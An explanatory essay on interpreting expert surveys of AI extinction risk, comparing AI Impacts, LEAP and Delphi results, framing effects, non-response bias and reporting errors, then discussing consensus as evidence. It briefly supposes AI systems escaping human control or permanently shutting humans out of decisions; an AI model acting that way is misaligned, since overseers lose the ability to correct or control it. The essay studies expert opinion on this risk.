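# How to weigh expert surveys on AI risk

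## What have experts been asked about AI risk, and what did they answer?

In expert surveys on AI risk, specialists estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. For more than a decade, researchers have surveyed people about the future of AI, mostly those who publish on machine learning and sometimes superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The public usually sees the results as a single percentage. How much to trust that percentage depends first on what question the respondents thought they were answering.

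The outcome at issue is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. People in the field also use the informal term p(doom) for one person's probability that AI will cause one, often without specifying a date or a precise outcome.

Three forecasts from the autumn of 2026 show what a bare percentage leaves out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The summary at the top of the article has "this decade" instead, which shortens the period from ten years to three or four. In *We Won't Know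 the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, in a sentence that gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The three men can't be ranked by pessimism from these figures, because Williams's overall estimate could be well below Irving's if he thinks regulation is likely.

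A survey at least puts the same words in front of everyone.

### One question taken apart

The most familiar wording comes from AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley that ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the general version of its extinction question, respondents estimate the probability of progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

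To answer this question carefully, a respondent has to forecast how capable AI systems will become, whether their makers will be able to control them, and how governments will react. Events could in principle settle those points. But the respondent also has to decide what counts as disempowerment on a par with extinction. Two researchers who agree on every forecast may still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe or a success if AI systems ran the economy and most of government, people lived long and comfortable lives, and nobody could take back control even if they wanted to. Respondents must also interpret the word "causing". If a state at war releases a pathogen that an AI system helped to design, the deaths could be attributed to AI advances or to the war.

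Respondents estimating the probability of human extinction from AI have no past frequency to use, because humanity has never gone extinct. They have to choose how to turn arguments into a probability. For example, they could start from the record of past technologies and adjust upward, or start from the argument for danger and lower the estimate to allow for possible mistakes. Computer science does not determine which starting point to use. This is a mixed question, meaning that the answer depends on both empirical forecasts and philosophical judgements, and a reader who sees only "5%" cannot tell how much each contributed.

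### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (journal version October 2025), reports the largest published round, conducted in October 2023. The team contacted researchers who had recently published in one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Participants were paid, and 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted. The other 85% may hold different views. The team gave random subsets of respondents different questions to keep the questionnaire short and to see how much phrasing affected the answers. The 2022 round had covered only NeurIPS and ICML and had 738 participants.

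Nearly all respondents received one question about the long-run consequences of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In these surveys, HLMI means that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not firms adopt them. Taken together, the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The question had them assume HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five kinds of outcome for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst category was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

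Respondents to this item have to assume that HLMI will arrive, even if they think it never will, so the 5% is not a probability that AI will in fact go extremely badly. The worst category is also loosely defined, since extinction is only an example of what belongs there, and a respondent could reasonably include a stable worldwide tyranny too.

Respondents also got one of three questions more directly about extinction. The general question quoted above went to 1,321 of them. The median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. A loss-of-control question, with 661 answers, named the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Its median was 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%. A third question, new in 2023 and with 655 answers, was again about future AI advances, in slightly different words. Its median was 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%. The often-repeated range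 of 38% to 51% comes from these three shares and the 38% on the HLMI item.

On the general question, the mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. Some news reports cite the mean and others the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the 1,321 individual responses with the answers of AI models. The responses range from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% of them range from 0% to 70%. The mean is higher than the median because an answer can be at most five points below the median but up to 95 points above it, and the high answers pull the mean up.

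A hypothetical panel of ten experts who answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70% has a median of 5% and a mean of 16.3%, very close to the real figures. If the two most worried members lowered their answers to 10% each, the mean would fall to 6.3% and the median would stay the same. The median describes a person in the middle of the field, and it would be the same whether the worried minority said 15% or 90%. The mean reflects how worried that minority is, but a few people can move it a long way. AI researchers don't share a single view on this question, so neither figure represents what they think as a group.

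A median can also exaggerate a change, as it did in the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in the same six venues, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analyzed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. According to the commentator Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents still answered 1% or less.

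The median estimate has therefore doubled, but the answers changed little overall. Pooled over the three questions, the share of answers at 10% or more was about 47% in 2023 and 51% a little over a year later. That shift of four or five percentage points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next, while the mean on the general question rose by about two points. Earlier surveys don't show a steady climb either. On the HLMI item, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

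These samples are also limited in whom they can represent. Portfolio reports the survey team's view that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which the team draws its invitations. That group would include Hubinger's colleagues. People who take part for other reasons can also give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the general question.

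Other teams have asked AI researchers questions that sound similar but differ in substance. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues cite this beside their own results, but a person could agree that such a catastrophe is plausible whether they thought its probability was 1% or 40%. They also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. That question did not cover disempowerment.

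In December 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with wrongly set goals. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in answer to an open question. That 3% is compatible with the extinction figures, although commentators who think those figures are inflated could cite it. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance that humans lose control and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

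### Deaths and losses by a fixed date

One way to make the question less mixed is to replace "disempowerment" with something countable and set a deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions in each wave. Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an AI-related disaster that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. That would be over 800 million deaths in a world of about eight billion people.

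Forecasters answered separately for two versions of the near future. In the slow scenario AI is still no more than a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario it can by then match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to HLMI. The median expert's probabilities were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
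| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each column gives estimates that are conditional on one scenario, so a reader who wants an overall forecast has to estimate how likely each scenario is. Someone who gives the rapid scenario 30% and the slow one 70%, ignoring everything in between, gets 4.4% by 2100. Someone who gives them 80% and 20% gets 8.4%. The 10% figure is the easiest to quote, but it is the overall forecast only for someone who is certain of rapid progress.

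In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules. This disagreement is more about politics than about machines, so experience in training neural networks gives little advantage in judging it.

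For the rapid scenario in the same wave, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause that would kill on that scale by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share of the risk was roughly 30%.

LEAP's question about deaths is clearer than one about existential catastrophe, but it covers different outcomes. It would miss an existential catastrophe in which AI systems permanently shut humans out of every important decision without killing many of them. It would also count a war brought about by AI that killed a billion people, even if humanity recovered and the war was therefore not an existential catastrophe. So the 10% in the rapid scenario neither confirms nor contradicts the 10% median from December 2024.

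A survey can also set a much lower threshold for "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 study with 272 international AI experts, usually known as the MIT Delphi study. In a Delphi study, panelists answer anonymously, give reasons, see what the others said, and may then revise their answers. This one had three rounds. The procedure is meant to remove disagreement caused by misread definitions and to keep famous panelists from swaying the rest. Many of the panelists are also co-authors of the paper, though the team states that nobody with competing interests worked on the design or the analysis.

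The panel judged 24 risks, among them false information, environmental harm, and AI with dangerous capabilities. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as damage to democratic norms or privacy. Assuming that organizations and governments carry on as they do now, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Among the five most severe risks, dangerous capabilities had the highest chance of a catastrophic outcome, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). In a scenario with practical countermeasures, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities,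 weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

The gap between 21.5% by 2030 and LEAP's 1% by 2030 in the rapid scenario probably comes mostly from the definitions. A million deaths is less than an eight-hundredth of LEAP's threshold, and the money criterion can be met without any deaths. That criterion, $100 billion, counts as a catastrophe in one survey, but the Forecasting Research Institute uses the same sum, or 50 deaths, to define what it calls a "smaller-scale" harm event. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Losses of that size are also not remote. People and firms in the United States reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $70 billion for 2031 if progress is rapid.

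Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, that the thresholds for deaths, money and institutions may not represent equally severe harms, and that small changes to those thresholds could push individual risks across the 10% line. The percentages are also panel means, so a few very high answers can raise them, as in the AI Impacts data. Adding up the 24 figures would not give the total risk from AI, because the categories overlap. For example, a system that helps someone synthesize a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

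So far, "10%" has appeared as a survey median, a forecast for one scenario, a reference line for 18 separate risks, and one man's estimate for the next decade. The table compares the survey figures.

| Source | Respondents | Date of answers | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, general question | 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI advances | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
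| Grace and colleagues, loss-of-control question | 661 AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | No date | Median 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI item | 2,704 AI researchers | October 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming HLMI exists | No date | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| AI Impacts' fourth round, general question, via Portfolio | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI advances | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
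| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale intangible harm, for each risk separately | Late 2030 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks, if current practice continues |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | AI experts on a standing panel | May–June 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

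## How far do the answers depend on wording and on who replies?

The surveys in the table above differ in respondents, outcomes and deadlines all at once, so comparing them can't show how much any one of those differences matters. A survey team can isolate one difference by splitting its respondents at random and asking the two groups the same question in different forms. If the gap between their answers is too large to be chance, it is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question whose substance is the same. AI Impacts has included such experiments in its surveys since 2016, and the largest effects are in answers about dates.

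### Seventeen years or thirty-four

For questions about dates, half the respondents in the 2023 round saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone by each. A person with a settled view could express the same forecast in either format. But for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 17 years away in the group that estimated years and 34 years away in the group that estimated probabilities. The difference was in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

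The gap appears in the raw answers, before any statistical processing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, reports that respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away at the median, while those who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at a median of 30%. People who are unsure may choose whatever answer looks moderate in the format they are given, perhaps a decade or two for a number of years and something well short of certainty for a percentage, but the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

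A change of noun has a much larger effect. Some respondents dated HLMI, which the survey defines in terms of *tasks*. Others dated the point at which machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the team calls full automation of labor. The 50% dates, from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds and from Portfolio for the latest, were:

| Survey round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
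|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet in 2023 the researchers, as a group, expected machines to master every occupation seven decades later than every task. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because one random subset of 1,714 people dated the tasks and another of 774 dated the occupations. For comparison, the HLMI date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT came out.

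Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that the two sets of questions differed in more than the noun. Only the HLMI version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who were asked about full automation first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. That exercise brings the hardest cases to mind just before the question about full automation, and I would guess it explains part of the gap.

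For a third, indirect estimate, the team asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years until human-level performance, compared with 24 years for the direct HLMI question and 93 for the question about occupations.

The answer to a yes-or-no question can stay the same despite considerable changes in wording. A biologist who accepts that humans and chimpanzees share ancestors will say so under any fair wording, because she is so confident that a phrase that lowered her confidence from 99.9% to 99% would still leave her answering "yes". When the answer is itself a probability, every such shift changes the result. Adamczewski remarks that, given framing effects of this size, purists might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable"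 and not merely divided.

### Extinction in percentages and in "1 in X"

Answers to the extinction questions seem to depend less on wording. AI Impacts used three versions in 2023, and the medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the third version was the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added, and the median was 5% with or without them.

The question about loss of control got the 10% median, twice that of the broader question about AI advances leading to extinction or disempowerment. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one route to those outcomes, and one route can't be more probable than all the routes together. People could also use perfectly controllable systems to destroy each other, for example. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The shares of respondents who gave at least 10% were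 closer, at 51% and 47%, so the doubling of the median overstates the inconsistency.

All three versions called for a percentage. Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, instead gave some respondents examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the usual prompt. A full six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, treats it as an open question whether the effect would appear in "highly quantitatively educated populations", so the respondents were probably neither AI researchers nor trained forecasters.

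If the effect did appear there, the 5% median could mostly reflect the format of the answer box. Grace argued against this in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. A researcher who believes 0.0001%, and thinks the form requires a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 and is unlikely to enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those can't all be attempts to write a tiny number. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. If a few minutes with some examples reliably cut people's estimates by a factor of a million, she would also expect people who think about the subject at length to lower theirs, and they don't. She grants that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might be better written as tiny fractions of a percent, but changing them would hardly move the mean and wouldn't move the median.

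This is a good reply to the idea that respondents believe one number and type another, but a weaker reply to the possibility that many of them have no number in mind until the form requires one. A percentage box suggests whole percentages, and a list of freak accidents suggests one in several hundred thousand, so neither format is neutral. The test also changed the examples and the answer format together, so we can't tell which of them lowered the estimates. A fair follow-up would vary the two separately, add a group that sees high-probability examples (such as the 1-in-6 chance in Russian roulette), and survey AI researchers. Until then, I think the test is a reason to distrust the precision of any extinction figure, but a weak reason to replace 5% with something near zero.

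### The 85% who did not reply

Random assignment makes the groups within a survey comparable with each other, but not with the people who never replied. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. If the other 85% hold different opinions, the result suffers from non-response bias. A larger sample with the same skew would reduce random error but not this bias.

On the HLMI item, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If the share among people who didn't reply were ten points lower, at 48%, the share across everyone contacted would be 49.5%, and the median would drop below 5%. Even then, nearly half the field would put the probability at 5% or more, so the difference would have to be far larger to mean that the field sees no danger.

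Grace's team tried to keep such differences small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team paid respondents $50 and sent an advance notice and many reminders. In 2022 it had also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation, including those of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. It saw no systematic effect on response rates, but Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation changed too.

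Hardly anyone who started answering left partway through, so few people could have left at that stage out of annoyance at questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

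The team also looked up the available demographic details of non-respondents. Women took part at about 66% of the base rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only around a tenth of the people contacted, so their lower participation had a limited effect on the results. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the base rate and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower participation would raise the overall figure.

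The 5% median is not the result of people who already worried about AI being more likely to fill in the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and the median was also 5% among those who had barely thought about the subject.

None of this can detect differences of opinion between people with similar demographics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received the invitation, read the questions and declined, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". A demographic comparison would count him only as a senior American researcher who didn't reply. No one knows how common such refusals are. In 2024 the team gave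 non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and twelve people out of tens of thousands did so. Two of the twelve said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. That is a fair defence of the team's competence, but the missing answers could still bias the results. She also proposes a better check, which is to pay some people much more than $50. If this brought in reluctant researchers and their estimates were lower, the difference would give an idea of the bias.

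Even a 100% response rate would not correct for selection into the profession. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone has a reason not to build it, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists career choice among the things that could bias researchers towards low estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, also warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

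### A larger survey with fewer replies

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% of whom named existential risk as their main worry. The survey was about 53% larger than the 2023 AI Impacts round, but its response rate was 4%. Grace, who has an obvious interest in the comparison, adds that the team wasn't transparent about how it chose the survey population, doesn't appear to report any effort to measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires.

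Its respondents were fairly positive about AI: 54% said it has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and 9% said the risks are greater (Tech Brew, 2025). Their most common concern was misinformation (77%), followed by the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry. A larger group raised concerns about the control or alignment of future advanced AI without calling it existential risk.

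The two surveys got similar answers where their questions overlap. In the 2023 AI Impacts round, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and the scenario that worried the most respondents was again false information, at 86%. Newspapers could easily present the surveys as opposites, with one finding researchers afraid of extinction and the other finding them relaxed, but the similar answers suggest to me that the contrast comes mainly from what the teams asked. The agreement is only weak evidence about non-response, because both surveys could be missing the same people.

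### Audiences that chose themselves

An audience at Harvard University in March 2026 shows how high estimates can be when respondents select themselves by interest in the danger. They had come to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department moderated and put counterarguments to him, and the two wrote up the results together. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after the talk. Before it, the median answer to a version of the AI Impacts general question was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%.

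The audience had paid attention to the title, but Kestin and Soares had also changed the question. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes one of the main reasons for hope. They also replaced the open box with seven ranges. The lowest was "under 5%", and the middle one was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". An AI researcher at the 2023 median would have had to choose between the bottom two. People with no firm view may well treat the middle of a scale as a moderate answer, and here the middle meant roughly 50%. Because the audience, the assumption, the scale and the year all changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gap.

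After the event the median was in the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine gave a higher answer than they had an hour earlier and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one. Estimates that moved this much in an evening can't have been very firmly held, although the groups are tiny and people who have just heard a persuasive speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

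A poll that the online publication Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026, is closer to an expert survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press account, describes the 103 respondents as researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That is in line with AI Impacts, but the match is weak evidence. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and these people answered an online poll a few weeks after an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger of extinction. Playtech notes that the results don't represent a consensus of the scientific community.

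The poll is more useful as another example of how wording affects answers. Nearly 64% of the same 103 researchers found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That is more than the share who gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance over most of a century. The questions also differed in substance, because the five-year one assumed a self-improving system and a major risk is less than a catastrophe. But a headline writer can still attribute either number to these researchers.

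### What happens to the answers afterwards

Researchers can also make mistakes when they report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) misreported the answers as the probabilities that experts assigned to the scenarios.

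The share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to be overexcited and choose "rapid", would answer 23%. Another forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise none will. If he reports the average share he expects, he will also answer 23%, even though the first forecaster gives rapid progress no chance. Similarly, a candidate who is expected to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

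Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a commenter called titotal, pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute changed the text. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will find the rapid scenario the closest match. The correction matters for anyone using the institute's later risk estimates, which are conditional on slow or rapid progress. The panel never gave a probability for the rapid scenario, so 23% is not a valid weight for those estimates.

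AI Impacts' published dates also depend on how the team combined the answers. Each person supplied three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a smooth curve through or near these points, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. Adamczewski examined each step and found that the type of curve made almost no difference to the overall result, although it fitted some individuals badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using the median instead of the mean made a large difference, as did treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and weighting them equally.

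When Adamczewski applies both changes and his own curves to the same answers, the 50% date for automating everything is 2073, compared with the usual HLMI figure of 2047. The 20% date moves from 2031 to 2048 and the 80% date from 2110 to 2103, so the forecast starts later and is more concentrated overall. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and he prefers it mainly for convenience. He is much surer that any summary should show the spread. For the year 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%.

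On the question about occupations, the probabilities respondents gave for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero or near certainty. The mean falls between the two clusters, so few respondents hold the view it represents.

Readers seldom learn that the survey produced two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap as an example of a framing effect, but it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues had asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under the easier definition, the two dates would be for different events, so a gap of several decades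 between them wouldn't be a framing effect.

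## Why is scientific consensus on evolution strong evidence?

Nearly all scientists accept that humans evolved, and people who have never examined a fossil or compared two genomes can reasonably believe it on the scientists' word. This is the standard example of a scientific consensus, in which nearly all researchers in the relevant field accept a stated claim after testing it against evidence.

In autumn 2014, the Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) online. It asked whether humans and other living things have evolved over time or have existed in their present form since the beginning of time. *Views on evolution among the public and scientists*, by the National Center for Science Education, reports that 98% chose evolution and 2% chose the alternative. Pew's *Elaborating on the Views of AAAS Scientists, Issue by Issue* (2015)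 reports that 99% of the working scientists with a doctorate chose evolution, compared with 65% of the American public.

Agreement on climate change varies more with how researchers measure it. In the same survey, 87% of AAAS members said that human activity is causing climate change, as did 93% of Earth scientists with doctorates and full-time jobs. Counts of publications give higher figures. In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled 3,000 of 88,125 climate-related papers published since 2012. They found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming, and concluded that the consensus exceeds 99% of the literature. That percentage includes any papers that had no reason to discuss the cause of warming, and it counts papers rather than researchers, who can each write many.

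Pew also cites a survey from about 2008 in which 82% of Earth scientists called human activity a significant factor in changing temperatures, while 98% of those with the most specialized climate expertise did. If the evidence is what persuades people, those who know it best should be the most convinced. But people who already accept the claim may also be more likely to enter the field, so the pattern doesn't prove that the evidence persuaded them.

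High agreement can also be very weak evidence. Soviet scientists agreed on Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation because those who didn't support it risked the Gulag, an example that Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) takes from earlier work. A poll of Soviet biologists at the time might have found agreement close to Pew's 98%.

### From agreement to a probability

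The two cases differ in how likely the agreement would have been if the claim were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(experts agree, if the claim is true) / P(experts agree, if the claim is false)

The strength of expert agreement as evidence is the ratio of its probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. A reader multiplies her prior odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose she started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the agreement is four times as likely when the claim is true, her odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. If it is 1,000 times as likely, they become 1,000 to 4, or 99.6%.

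| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.6% |

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a reader's confidence in a claim from 1% to about 91%. With a ratio of 4, her conclusion still depends largely on what she believed beforehand. The ratio for the Soviet biologists was about 1, since they had the same reason to profess agreement whether Lysenko was right or wrong, so their agreement should not have made anyone more confident in his theory.

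The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose argument Miller summarizes, applies the same test to each additional expert. A second opinion adds weight only to the extent that the second person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, their agreement adds no weight to his opinion.

### Many experts, few independent opinions

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about juries that helps explain why agreement among many people can be persuasive. It applies when a group votes on a yes-or-no question, each member is more likely than not to vote correctly, and the votes are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

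If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right less often as the group grows, and in a group of 101 it is right about 2% of the time.

The theorem can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Someone who is right 60% of the time is 1.5 times as likely to vote "yes" when the true answer is yes as when it is no, and each "no" vote cancels out a "yes". If the votes are independent, these ratios multiply, so a vote of 59 to 42, a margin of 17, gives a ratio of 1.5 to the 17th power, or about 985. That would raise a 20% probability to more than 99%. Real committees deserve less trust than that because their members went to the same universities, read the same papers and talk to each other, so they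 tend to make the same mistakes.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this costs when experts give numerical estimates. In general, a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case there are *n* equally reliable experts, and the errors of any two of them have the same correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then as precise as the average of this many independent experts:

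n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from how errors cancel. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *m* independent experts has an error variance of σ²/m, because mistakes in opposite directions offset each other. Correlated mistakes offset each other less, so the average of *n* experts has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

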